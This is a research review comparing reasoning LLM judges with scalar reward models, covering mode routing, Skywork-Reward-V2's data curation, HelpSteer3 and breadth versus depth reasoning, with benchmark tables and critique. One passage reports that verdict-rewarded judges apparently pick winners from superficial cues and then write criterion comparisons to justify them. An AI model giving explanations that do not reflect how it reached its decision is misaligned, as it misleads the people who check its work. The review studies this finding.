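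That explanation is only partly convincing here. The thinking judge also gave option I as the right answer, which seems to be a factual mistake. The non-thinking judge favoured B for being more detailed and for giving a single answer. Its preference for detail had led it to the wrong verdict on the factors of 7, so its correct verdict on the tuning fork may have been luck.

The examples suggest that thinking may not help when the verdict is obvious, as with Mars, or when it depends on a fact that the judge doesn't know and can't work out, as with the tuning fork. Zhang and colleagues describe the tasks with little or no gain as "simpler evaluations", but JudgeBench's knowledge questions are college-level and have up to ten options. The three cases were selected as illustrations, so they don't show how common each pattern is.

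### A router that selects when to think

If the benefit of thinking depends on the question, it should be possible to predict where it will help. Zhang and colleagues trained a router, a small four-layer network that selects the mode for each pair, and called the method RACER. The router receives only embeddings of the prompt and the two answers, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text's content. It never sees the judge's verdict or reasoning. For each training pair, they recorded whether the judge was right in each mode and how many tokens it used. The objective is

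maximise E[verdict matches the label], subject to E[cost] ≤ C,

where C is the token budget and a cost of 1 means never thinking. RACER also gives extra weight to training pairs on which the current choices do badly, so that the router holds up better when the mix of questions changes.

On held-out pairs that resembled the training data, the router matched and often beat the accuracy of reasoning on every pair, with about half the compute. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Llama-based models, one that reasons at length and one that doesn't. Reasoning on every pair scored 79.9% with 4.1 times the compute of the non-reasoning model. The router scored 79.4% with 2.1 times the compute and 80.4% with 2.5 times, while switching between the models at random scored 73.0% with about 2.4 times.

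These results show that the text of a pair can help predict whether thinking will improve the verdict. They also support the claim that thinking does harm on some pairs, because if it never made a correct verdict wrong, a router could at best match constant thinking. Some verdicts will change by chance when a judge runs twice on the same pair, but a router can't predict those changes from an embedding, so the harm must be partly systematic.

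An embedding reflects the length, format and style of the answers as well as the subject of the question, so the router's success does not show that subject is what matters. The saving of about half also depends on the data. Half of the 40,000 training pairs came from mathematics and code datasets, so a router that had learned only to recognise those subjects could skip thinking on much of the rest. On benchmarks outside the training distribution, the router still beat random switching for the same amount of compute, but the extra compute that thinking requires varies between datasets. For the 4B judge, thinking took 11.2 times as many tokens on one general instruction set and 3.4 times as many on a safety set.

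Asking the judge itself could not replace using a router. When Zhang and colleagues asked each Qwen3 model whether it needed to think about a pair, the model's output was yes more than 99% of the time.

### Switching on the judge's uncertainty

A judge's probabilities are more informative than its answer to that question. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to give either an immediate verdict or a reasoned one. They first trained the model to give its preference, A or B, in the first token. They then added the word "tie" to the prompt as a signal to reason, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. Because the model was trained in both modes, its immediate verdicts are a fairer baseline than those of a reasoning model with its thinking switched off.

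The model starts with an immediate verdict, A or B, and reasons only if two measures of confidence are both low. One is the gap between the probabilities of A and B. The other falls when the model gives more probability to other tokens. A measure is low if it is below its average for correct verdicts in the training set. For the gap, that average is 0.64 in the 8B model. If A has a probability of 0.90 and B of 0.08, the gap is 0.82 and the immediate verdict stands. If the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.20, the gap is 0.55, and the model reasons if the other measure is also low.

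The table shows each mode's accuracy, in percent, when the model used that mode on every pair. Gains are in brackets, in percentage points.

| Benchmark and domain | 4B, immediate → reasoned | 8B, immediate → reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 73.1 → 87.2 (+14.1) | 75.7 → 89.4 (+13.7) |
| RM-Bench, code | 61.8 → 65.9 (+4.1) | 64.9 → 75.8 (+10.9) |
| RM-Bench, chat | 75.8 → 76.6 (+0.8) | 82.7 → 83.9 (+1.2) |
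| RM-Bench, safety | 92.1 → 93.4 (+1.3) | 93.1 → 94.5 (+1.4) |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 66.8 → 77.0 (+10.2) | 58.6 → 77.6 (+19.0) |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | 75.4 → 82.1 (+6.7) | 78.4 → 82.1 (+3.7) |
| JudgeBench, coding | 65.5 → 70.2 (+4.7) | 67.9 → 81.0 (+13.1) |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 63.6 → 58.0 (−5.6) | 62.6 → 61.9 (−0.7) |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 86.8 → 93.8 (+7.0) | 89.1 → 94.8 (+5.7) |
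| RewardBench, Chat | 90.9 → 93.9 (+3.0) | 88.1 → 94.4 (+6.3) |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 78.2 → 80.3 (+2.1) | 84.2 → 85.0 (+0.8) |
| RewardBench, Safety | 86.4 → 88.9 (+2.5) | 86.3 → 89.5 (+3.2) |

Most of this evidence supports selective reasoning. Every gain above 7 points is in mathematics, code or reasoning puzzles, and the only losses are in knowledge. The exception is RewardBench's easy Chat category, where the 8B model gained more than it did in Reasoning. Its immediate verdicts in Chat were less accurate than the 4B model's, so reasoning may have had unusually many errors to correct.

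The rule for switching to reasoning ignores the type of task, and its decisions follow task type only on some benchmarks. On RM-Bench, the 4B model kept its immediate verdict on 83.4% of safety pairs, 39.0% of chat pairs, 7.4% of mathematics pairs and 1.2% of code pairs. But on RewardBench, the 8B model kept its immediate verdict more often in Reasoning (47.5%) than in Chat (38.1%). The 4B model also used reasoning on 91% of JudgeBench's knowledge pairs, the only domain where reasoning made it less accurate. Low confidence indicates that a pair is hard for the judge, but reasoning won't necessarily make the verdict more accurate.

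With the switching rule, the 8B model scored 92.0% on RewardBench, 87.9% on RM-Bench and 73.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 91.9%, 88.2% and 72.4% when it always reasoned. The rule used 39% fewer tokens on RewardBench but only 6% fewer on JudgeBench, where the model's confidence was rarely high. Of the 952 errors on RM-Bench that reasoning could fix, the rule sent 906 to the reasoning mode.

*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's uncertainty by how often its repeated answers agree. The model, E-GRM, answers each prompt five times in parallel. If at least four answers agree, it outputs that answer. Otherwise it writes several chains of thought, and a small scoring model picks the best. On MATH, a set of competition problems, E-GRM skipped the long reasoning on 58% of problems and scored 78.4%, compared with 75.2% for a version that always reasoned. Average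 time per problem fell from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds, and arithmetic operations fell from 23.4 to 15.7 trillion. Both are reductions of about a third, although the paper's text gives them as 62% and 49%.

Xue and colleagues also tried a crude version of switching by task type, in which the model reasoned only if the prompt contained words such as "calculate" or "prove". These keywords were a poor guide to whether a problem needed several steps. On 500 problems in arithmetic, logic and science, the rule scored 70.5%, compared with 75.1% for reasoning every time and 78.4% for E-GRM.

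E-GRM solves problems in these experiments, so they provide little evidence about judging. On the judging benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench, its average scores are within 0.3 points of those of the always-reasoning RM-R1 models of the same size built on Qwen 2.5. This suggests that selective reasoning need not reduce accuracy, but the two families also differ in training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning selectively.

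### Whether the pattern holds for larger judges

Zhang and colleagues found that choosing the better mode helps larger models less, which may partly be because larger models guess less. If a judge guesses independently in both modes, at least one guess is right three times out of four, so a perfect choice between them appears to add a great deal, but no real router could achieve that gain. The same caution applies to Wu and colleagues' calculation that a perfect choice of mode would raise their 8B model to 90.3% on JudgeBench. Reasoning corrected 25.7% of the model's verdicts there and changed 18.1% from right to wrong, and many of those changes could be luck.

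The benefit of thinking did not shrink steadily as model size increased. In Zhang and colleagues' overall results, thinking removed 28% of the 1.7B model's errors, 25% of the 4B model's and 32% of the 8B model's.

Users can set the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger judge, to low, medium or high. On JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues report accuracies of 70.6%, 76.6% and 80.9% respectively. Wu and colleagues break down o3-mini's results by type of task, and the pattern is similar to that of their own models. From low to high effort, accuracy rose from 69.4% to 89.8% on reasoning puzzles and from 83.3% to 100% in coding, but only from 83.4% to 87.5% in mathematics and from 63.0% to 67.5% in knowledge. Accuracy in knowledge was slightly lower at medium effort than at low. All three settings involve some reasoning, so these figures don't show how o3-mini would do with none.

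Evidence on consistency suggests that some strong judges don't need to explain their verdicts in writing, even on hard questions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares the same judges with and without explanations of their verdicts. On the easier of its two question sets, verdicts generally became less consistent without explanations. On the harder set, weaker models became much less consistent, but some of the strongest stayed as consistent or improved slightly. The comparison measured only consistency, so the strongest judges may still have been less accurate without explanations.

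## The case that a well-trained scalar scorer is enough

Some researchers doubt that written reasoning explains the accuracy of reasoning judges. Developers often build these judges on newer base models, including ones already trained to solve problems, and compare them with scalar scorers built on older models and older preference data. These researchers attribute much of the reported advantage to the base model or the data, and think a scalar scorer with an equally good base model and data would be as accurate.

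It would also need far less computing time. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) timed a scalar scorer with 70 billion parameters at 0.25 seconds per comparison, and reasoning judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters at 5 to 16 seconds on the same hardware.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* supports this case with scalar scorers of at most 8 billion parameters, trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The work focused on data because changes to the method had helped so little. Several groups had modified the loss function of an earlier 27B Skywork model, and none of the variants beat the original on average.

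### How Skywork-Reward-V2 selected its training pairs

The developers gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people labelled a small "gold" set for testing, and language models labelled a larger "silver" set for training. The human annotators had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have code run. They could consult language models but had to make the final judgment themselves.

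This stage ran for eight rounds. In each round, the developers trained a scalar scorer on the silver set, tested it on the gold set and searched the unlabelled pairs for ones like those it found difficult. If p is the probability that the scorer gave to the correct verdict, the number of similar pairs to fetch was

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise 8(1 − p), rounded up.

The developers therefore added eight similar pairs for each wrong verdict, and three for a correct verdict with p = 0.7. Language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds, the developers had about a million pairs.

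The second stage used no human labelling. The best scorer from the first stage was run on tens of millions of further pairs. Pairs kept their existing label if the scorer's ranking matched it, and language models judged the rest again. Another scorer, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided a second check.

Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the small starting set didn't improve the scorer, and filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points to the average score. How the annotators worked mattered more. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points to a starting average of 71.0. Giving them notes on what a good answer needed raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol with search and code execution raised it to 3.2.

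The scalar scorer writes out no reasoning when it judges, but people and language models did much of the checking when they labelled its training data. These results therefore show that some of the checking can happen before training, not that it is unnecessary.

### Results beside reasoning judges of the same size

The table compares 8B scalar scorers with reasoning judges built on the same base models. Scores are percentages. The judge by Jiao and colleagues first chooses up to three criteria that matter for the question and lists possible faults in each answer. It then rereads the answers with those faults in mind.

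| Reward model | Base model | Training pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar) | Qwen3 8B | 26 million | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Jiao and colleagues (reasoning) | Qwen3 8B | about 140,000 | 91.0 | 85.0 | – |
| Wu and colleagues (always reasoning) | Qwen3 8B | 20,000 | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar) | Llama 3.1 8B | 26 million | 96.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
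| J1 (reasoning) | Llama 3.1 8B | 22,000 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 |

On Qwen3, the scalar scorer leads on RewardBench but trails on RM-Bench. It falls behind Jiao and colleagues' judge mostly on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, in which the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted than the right one. The scorer got 70.1% of these right, and the judge got 76.1%. On the easy comparisons, where style favours the right answer, both scored about 92%.

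The scalar scorer's one-point lead on JudgeBench comes from a difference in averaging. Its 73.4% gives equal weight to four categories: knowledge (154 pairs), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42). When every pair counts equally, the scalar scorer's accuracy is 71.7%, and that of Wu and colleagues' judge, calculated from its category results, is 71.8%.

With Llama as the base model, the scalar scorer far outperforms J1 on every benchmark, though J1's 42.0% on JudgeBench probably reflects the rule that counts contradictory verdicts as wrong. The Llama scorer also beat the Qwen3 scorer by 10.2 points on RM-Bench after training on the same data. That gap is larger than either reasoning judge's lead over the Qwen3 scorer, so the choice of base model can determine whether scalar scorers or reasoning judges score higher.

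The table doesn't show that a scalar scorer matches a reasoning judge trained on the same data. Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million pairs, 1,300 times as many as the 20,000 Wu and colleagues used. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on their pairs, its immediate verdicts scored 80.3% on RM-Bench, 7.9 points below its reasoned ones. Reasoning may therefore make up for a shortage of data. But in an earlier Skywork run, about 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8B scorer to beat the best previous open scalar scorer, which had 70 billion parameters.

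A collection drawn from so many public sources may also resemble the benchmarks more closely than a small one does. This matters because reasoning judges did better than scalar scorers on out-of-distribution pairs in the matched training comparison by Mahan and colleagues.

### Two kinds of reward model from one dataset

To control for differences in training data, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, trained scalar scorers and reasoning judges on the same human preferences. They collected about 40,000 comparisons covering general questions, science and engineering, code, and languages other than English. Three to five people judged each pair. Those judging code had worked as software engineers, and those judging science had relevant degrees.

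Wang and colleagues could not use the same base model for the scalar scorers and the reasoning judges. They trained the scalar scorers from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model. Reasoning judges trained from that model failed, so the team switched them to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a related model already trained to reason. They concluded that reasoning judges need a base model that thinks before it responds.

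An ordinary instruction-following model can become a good reasoning judge. Jiao and colleagues list a score of 82.1% on RM-Bench for EvalPlanner, a reasoning judge that other researchers built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with a different training method. But the best scalar scorer that Wang and colleagues built on the same model scored 82.4%, so reasoning brought no visible advantage, although the two differ in training data.

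The RM-Bench accuracies below are from Wang and colleagues, with the scalar scorer first and the reasoning judge second. "English" combines the three English-language parts. HelpSteer2 is an older set of about 9,000 comparisons.

| Training data | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75.4 / 73.6 | 84.5 / 92.7 | 69.3 / 74.7 | 90.4 / 90.4 | 79.9 / 82.8 |
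| Other languages | 86.2 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 91.9 | 66.8 / 74.7 | 94.1 / 92.9 | 82.4 / 84.2 |
| All of HelpSteer3 | 73.6 / 73.7 | 82.7 / 91.4 | 66.1 / 75.0 | 91.4 / 90.6 | 78.5 / 82.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.6 / 69.9 | 74.1 / 91.2 | 63.7 / 73.9 | 93.8 / 92.0 | 77.3 / 81.7 |

The reasoning judges scored higher than the scalar scorers in every comparison in mathematics and code. In safety the two were within 2 points of each other, and in chat (here, factual correctness) the scalar scorers led or were level. After training on other languages, the reasoning judges led by 1.8 points overall, but they trailed by 9.0 points in chat and led by 9.5 in mathematics.

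Changing the training data from HelpSteer2 to the English parts of HelpSteer3 raised the scalar scorer's accuracy in mathematics by 10.4 points, but the reasoning judge's by only 1.5. The reasoning judge probably got most of its mathematical ability from its base model, while the scalar scorer relied on the preference data to bring out its ability. Wang and colleagues attribute the reasoning judges' higher overall scores to writing a critique before scoring, but the different base model is an equally good explanation. Separating the two explanations would require training a scalar scorer on the 49B reasoning model.

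More data on a subject did not always help. The scalar scorer trained only on code comparisons scored 65.5% on RM-Bench's code pairs, while the one trained only on science and engineering scored 68.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happened because they instructed annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, whereas the benchmark's labels depend only on correctness.

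The choice of training data also changed how much style affected a scalar scorer's accuracy. The scorer trained on English comparisons scored the right answer higher 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. For the scorer trained on other languages, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Some of the errors that reasoning is supposed to prevent can therefore come from the preference data.

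### High averages and weak mathematics

The results of older scalar scorers count against this view. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 95.1% on RewardBench, higher than every version of RM-R1, but only 70.9% on RM-Bench in the comparison by Jiao and colleagues. It scored 99.1% in RewardBench's Reasoning category, but 65.6% in mathematics and 56.8% in code on RM-Bench.

Part of that difference comes from a flaw in RewardBench. Wang and colleagues point out that the right and wrong solutions to its mathematics problems present their final answers in different formats, so a scorer can tell them apart without checking the mathematics. INF-ORM was also sensitive to style. It scored 44.8% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, worse than guessing, because it often preferred a wrong answer that was presented more elaborately.

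Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, from the first generation of Skywork models, has a similar profile. Wang and colleagues report RM-Bench scores of 94.3% in safety, 71.8% in chat, 59.2% in mathematics and 56.6% in code. Its overall score of 70.5% doesn't show this variation. Of the 15 scalar scorers for which Jiao and colleagues give scores by category, most scored above 85% in safety but none reached 60% in code.

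Jiao and colleagues conclude that scalar scorers "plateau on reasoning tasks". They argue that making a single score cover facts, logic, safety and style spreads the model's attention too thinly. But their list of scalar scorers omits Skywork-Reward-V2. The highest average they report for a scalar scorer on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB is INF-ORM's 78.8%. The 8B Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 85.8% on the same three benchmarks, based on the scores in its paper, higher than the 84.2% of Jiao and colleagues' own 14B judge. The limit on the older scorers therefore doesn't apply to every scalar scorer.

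### Small reasoning judges

Defenders of scalar scorers can reply that some reasoning judges are weak too. JudgeLRM-7B averaged 64.3% on the same three benchmarks, below all nine scalar scorers in Jiao and colleagues' main comparison. InternLM2-7B-Reward, a scalar scorer of the same size, averaged 73.9%. Jiao and colleagues infer that reasoning brings clear gains only in models with more than 14 billion parameters.

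Their own results don't support that threshold, since their 8B judge averaged 82.6%. Small reasoning judges can also do well in one subject despite a low average. The 7B version of RM-R1 built on a DeepSeek reasoning model averaged about 69%, less than InternLM2-7B-Reward, but scored 83.9% in mathematics on RM-Bench, 12.5 points more than that scorer. The 7B version built on Qwen 2.5 Instruct scored only 67.0% in mathematics. Both versions write out their reasoning, so the difference fits the claim that much of a reasoning judge's skill comes from its base model.

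### What the leaderboards can settle

Leaderboard scores can disprove claims that a type of model cannot do something. One scalar scorer reached 92.8% on RM-Bench, so not all scalar scorers are limited to about 70% there.

But leaderboards are too imprecise to rank models a few points apart, because research groups get different results for the same model. INF-ORM's accuracy on RM-Bench is 70.9% in *Think Twice*, 73.8% in the comparison by Wu and colleagues and 75.4% in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. RRM-32B, the reasoning judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, scores 84.0% on the same benchmark in *Think Twice* and 73.1% in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*.

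Results by category are more useful for asking whether newer scalar scorers have caught up in mathematics and code or only on average. On JudgeBench, the answer differs between the two subjects:

| Reward model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B (scalar) | 70.1 | 67.3 | 82.1 | 73.8 |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 61.9 | 77.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
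| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B (scalar) | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qwen3 30B (reasoning) | 73.4 | 89.8 | 82.1 | 95.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |

Scalar scorers now match reasoning judges in mathematics and beat them in knowledge, but they still trail in coding and logical reasoning. On the same 8B base model the gaps are 7 and 10 points, and they are wider against larger judges. The 8B coding gap is only three pairs, but the Llama scorer trails the 30B judge by seven pairs in coding and 14 in logical reasoning.

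The result in mathematics is uncertain because it rests on only 56 pairs. On RM-Bench, which has many more, the scalar scorers trained on HelpSteer3 trailed by 8 to 10 points in mathematics, although they had far less training data than Skywork-Reward-V2 and were built on a base model not trained to reason. On RewardBench 2, the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 77.6% in mathematics, also below Gemini 2.5 Flash at 81.1%.

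A scalar scorer can beat a model that reasons even when the answer is checkable. In RewardBench 2's category for precise instructions, where a program can check whether a response follows them, the Llama scorer reached 66.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 55.3%. But the Qwen3 8B scorer, trained on the same pairs as the Llama scorer, reached only 49.1%.

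## The case for matching the kind of reasoning to the task

A judge can reason by comparing two answers on a list of criteria, or by solving the problem itself and checking which answer agrees with its solution. Some researchers think this choice matters more than whether the judge reasons at all. Xue and colleagues, by contrast, use the judge's uncertainty to decide only whether it should reason at length.

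In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues distinguish breadth reasoning, which covers many criteria, from depth reasoning, which solves the task before judging the answer. They expect breadth to suit preference tasks, where a good answer has to meet several demands, and depth to suit correctness tasks, where one wrong step can decide the verdict. They claim that using the wrong kind of reasoning makes a judge less accurate.

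RM-R1 also matches its reasoning to the task by choosing between a rubric and a solution. A judging prompt in *J-Zero* (2026) tells the judge to sort each question into one of six domains, then reason in a way that suits the domain. For example, the judge must work out the answer itself for mathematics, and consider the stated constraints, coherence, craft and originality for writing.

### How Mix-GRM builds the two kinds of reasoning

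Mix-GRM is a judge with 8 billion parameters that learned both kinds of reasoning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, to write its first training texts. They first had DeepSeek-V3 compare two answers in free prose, using a standard judging prompt. These rationales are the baseline in the experiments.

DeepSeek-V3 then split each rationale into units:

rationale → (p₁, j₁, v₁), …, (p_K, j_K, v_K), with K usually between 3 and 5.

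Here p is a principle (such as following the instruction), j is a judgment of how the two answers compare on that principle, and v is a sub-verdict on which answer is better by that principle alone.

DeepSeek-V3 made each breadth rationale by writing at least two ordinary rationales for the same pair and merging their units. It combined principles with the same meaning into one, kept the majority sub-verdict, and dropped the rarest principles. The merging step could not add new information.

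To make a depth rationale, DeepSeek-V3 first solved the task. It then chose the one to three most important principles from the list and replaced the old judgments with new ones based on its solution. It also copied the solution into the first unit.

Unlike an ordinary rationale, a depth rationale therefore contains a solution, and it usually considers fewer criteria. If depth rationales do badly on preference tasks, either difference could be the cause.

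### One chat question and one mathematics question

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan. Answer A gives a detailed history in English, while answer B, which is labelled better, is in Japanese. The breadth rationale included a principle about language and led to B. The depth rationale answered the historical question and assessed how fully each answer covered the context. It led to A, as did the ordinary rationale. Anyone can check the deciding requirement, which is to reply in the user's language, so the example shows the value of covering more criteria but provides little evidence about judging taste.

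A mathematics problem in *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows the opposite case. The point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on y = f(x). Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Answer B gets 10, but Answer A halves the x-coordinate instead of doubling it and gets (2, 2), with a sum of 4.

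A depth rationale starts with the substitution, so the judge can reject 4 immediately. A breadth rationale might compare the answers on accuracy, clarity and completeness. Both answers set out their steps clearly, and the judge has little basis for deciding which is accurate without a solution of its own. Sun and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct could solve this problem. As a judge, however, it approved A's change to the coordinates and chose A. After they trained it to solve the problem before judging, it chose B.

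### Accuracy before and after reinforcement learning

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained four judges from Qwen3-8B-Base. One learned from ordinary rationales, one from breadth rationales, and one from depth rationales. The fourth, Mix-GRM, learned from breadth rationales on preference examples and depth rationales on correctness examples. They trained each judge first by imitation on about 9,000 examples, then by reinforcement learning on about 21,000, with a reward that depended only on the verdict. For testing, they regrouped tasks from RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, RMB and PPE into preference tasks and correctness tasks.

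The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Reasoning in training | Preference, after imitation | Correctness, after imitation | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixed (Mix-GRM) | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

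After imitation, the results fit the prediction. Breadth scored 1.1 points higher than ordinary reasoning on preference and 2.0 lower on correctness, while depth scored 2.3 lower on preference and 0.6 higher on correctness. Length is unlikely to explain this contrast, since the breadth judge wrote an average of 824 tokens per verdict and the depth judge 702.

After reinforcement learning, the depth judge caught up with the breadth judge on preference tasks and led by 6.2 points on correctness tasks, so a developer who could use only one kind of reasoning would do better with depth. In the abstract of the published version, Zhang, Wang and colleagues write that a mismatch between reasoning and task "directly degrades performance". The results for the finished judges only partly support this claim. The breadth judge trailed ordinary reasoning by 4.9 points on correctness tasks, but the depth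 judge beat ordinary reasoning by 2.1 points on preference tasks.

Reinforcement learning improved ordinary reasoning by 4.2 points on correctness tasks but only 0.7 on preference tasks. This fits the view that reasoning helps mainly where there is something to check. It also means that a judge can improve this much on correctness tasks without learning a special structure. After reinforcement learning, depth reasoning scored only 1.3 points higher than ordinary reasoning on these tasks.

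### The tests behind the preference average

The preference average combines tests that measure quite different things. Each cell in the table below gives the accuracies of the ordinary, breadth and depth judges, in that order.

| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, chat | 81.6 / 83.7 / 80.3 | 83.0 / 86.2 / 85.3 |
| RewardBench 2, staying on topic | 76.6 / 84.5 / 72.2 | 86.7 / 88.9 / 89.3 |
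| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 34.4 / 33.8 / 28.1 | 29.4 / 28.8 / 26.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 63.3 / 65.9 / 70.6 | 68.5 / 70.1 / 75.6 |
| RMB, helpfulness | 80.5 / 77.9 / 70.1 | 73.8 / 79.2 / 75.4 |
| PPE, human votes | 64.3 / 63.5 / 63.1 | 65.8 / 66.0 / 66.0 |
| PPE, precise instructions | 55.9 / 55.6 / 54.1 | 57.1 / 55.3 / 56.4 |

The team counted RM-Bench's chat pairs as a preference test, but they test factual correctness, so they belong with the correctness tasks. Depth did best on them at both stages, as the matching view would predict. Without them, breadth would lead depth on preference after reinforcement learning by 71.2% to 69.9%, so the tie at 71.0% depends partly on how the team sorted the tests.

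The kind of reasoning made almost no difference on the human votes in PPE, the clearest case of a preference task. After imitation, ordinary reasoning was slightly ahead of both alternatives. After reinforcement learning, all four judges, including Mix-GRM at 65.9%, scored within 0.2 points of each other. Breadth's advantage over depth comes mostly from RMB's helpfulness pairs, but no judge scored as high on those pairs after reinforcement learning as the ordinary judge had before it.

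Depth's effect on correctness after imitation also varied widely between tests, although it averaged a gain of 0.6 points. The depth judge scored 11.8 points higher than the ordinary one on PPE's mathematics pairs and 6.9 higher on its exam questions, but 6.0 lower on RewardBench 2's mathematics and 5.3 lower on RMB's code. Breadth did clearer harm in mathematics, where the breadth judge scored 6.0 to 17.1 points below the ordinary one on all four tests after reinforcement learning.

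That harm may depend on how developers build breadth rationales. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues merged four rationales and kept the ten most frequent principles. The resulting judge scored 71.8% and 72.7%, apparently on preference and correctness. The second score is slightly higher than the 72.2% for ordinary reasoning after imitation and almost equal to the 72.8% for depth.

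### Whether the match produces the accuracy

Mix-GRM used the intended kind of reasoning on 73% of test items after imitation and 95% after reinforcement learning. The reward was not explicitly based on the kind of reasoning, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned the best match by itself. But its imitation data had already paired breadth with preference tasks and depth with correctness tasks, so reinforcement learning may only have strengthened that pattern. The depth-only judge also gained 5.1 points on preference tasks from reinforcement learning, although its imitation data contained no breadth rationales.

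Verdicts can also become more accurate without the written reasoning improving. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained judges that write a rubric, compare the answers on each criterion and then give a verdict. When the reward depended mainly on the verdict, reinforcement learning raised verdict accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9%, but accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers suspect that the judge picks a winner from superficial cues and then writes comparisons to support its choice.

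The same experiment also gives some support for better-structured reasoning. Chen, Zhao and colleagues added guidance from reference rubrics and a reward for agreeing with a separate model that saw only one criterion at a time. Accuracy rose to 65.8% on individual criteria and 76.7% on verdicts.

### Solving first in other judges

Sun and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a judge needs its own solution on correctness tasks. The models they tested misjudged 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they could solve. When the prompt included the correct answer, models of very different ability all judged about 95% of the pairs correctly.

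They then trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct to solve each task before judging it, with half the reward for the solution and half for the verdict. Compared with rewarding only the verdict, this raised accuracy on PPE's correctness pairs from 62.5% to 65.5% and on its human votes from 62.7% to 64.3%. Solving first therefore does not necessarily hurt accuracy on preference tasks. But the gain on human votes is small and may be due to chance, since they tested at most 512 pairs from each subset. Some of the gain on human votes may also come from human preferences that a Skywork-Reward-V2 scalar scorer had already learned, since they used it to grade the judge's attempt on tasks without a known answer.

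The training data had a much larger effect. The judge scored 60.4% on human votes before training. With the same solve-first method, it scored 54.7% after training on mathematics alone, 59.8% after Sun and colleagues added exam-style questions, and 64.3% after they added human preferences. A judge that solves first can therefore become worse at predicting preferences because its training data doesn't include any. Mix-GRM's comparison avoids this problem because its four judges were trained on the same mix of subjects.

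Depth reasoning also depends on the judge's ability to solve the task. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models mark single answers as right or wrong, either with ordinary reasoning or with the model's own earlier answer as a reference. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the reference helped only models that answered more than half the questions correctly. A model whose reference is wrong can reject a right answer because the two disagree. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ between datasets.

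Deep reasoning also helps outside mathematics. *Think-RM* (Hong et al., 2025) describes its long-reasoning judge as "depth-oriented" and reports gains of 12% in mathematics on RM-Bench and more than 10% in Chat Hard on RewardBench. Chat Hard consists largely of trick answers, so the label "chat" is a poor guide to which kind of reasoning will help.

### Small differences and a missing control

Zhang, Wang and colleagues report neither error bars nor repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences would recur. In another experiment, training on all the synthesised rationales gave a score of 69.8%, and training only on those that reached the correct verdict gave 70.1%, a difference they call negligible. Depth's gain of 0.6 points on correctness after imitation is only twice as large. It also depends on the method of averaging, and rises to 1.5 points if every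 test, rather than every benchmark, counts equally.

Mix-GRM's lead over the depth judge is similarly fragile. On preference tasks, it led by 1.6 points after reinforcement learning. About 70% of that lead comes from RewardBench 2's precise instructions category, where Mix-GRM scored 37.5% and the depth judge 26.3%. This category has checkable labels and 160 prompts, so the gap is 18 prompts. On correctness tasks, Mix-GRM led by one point.

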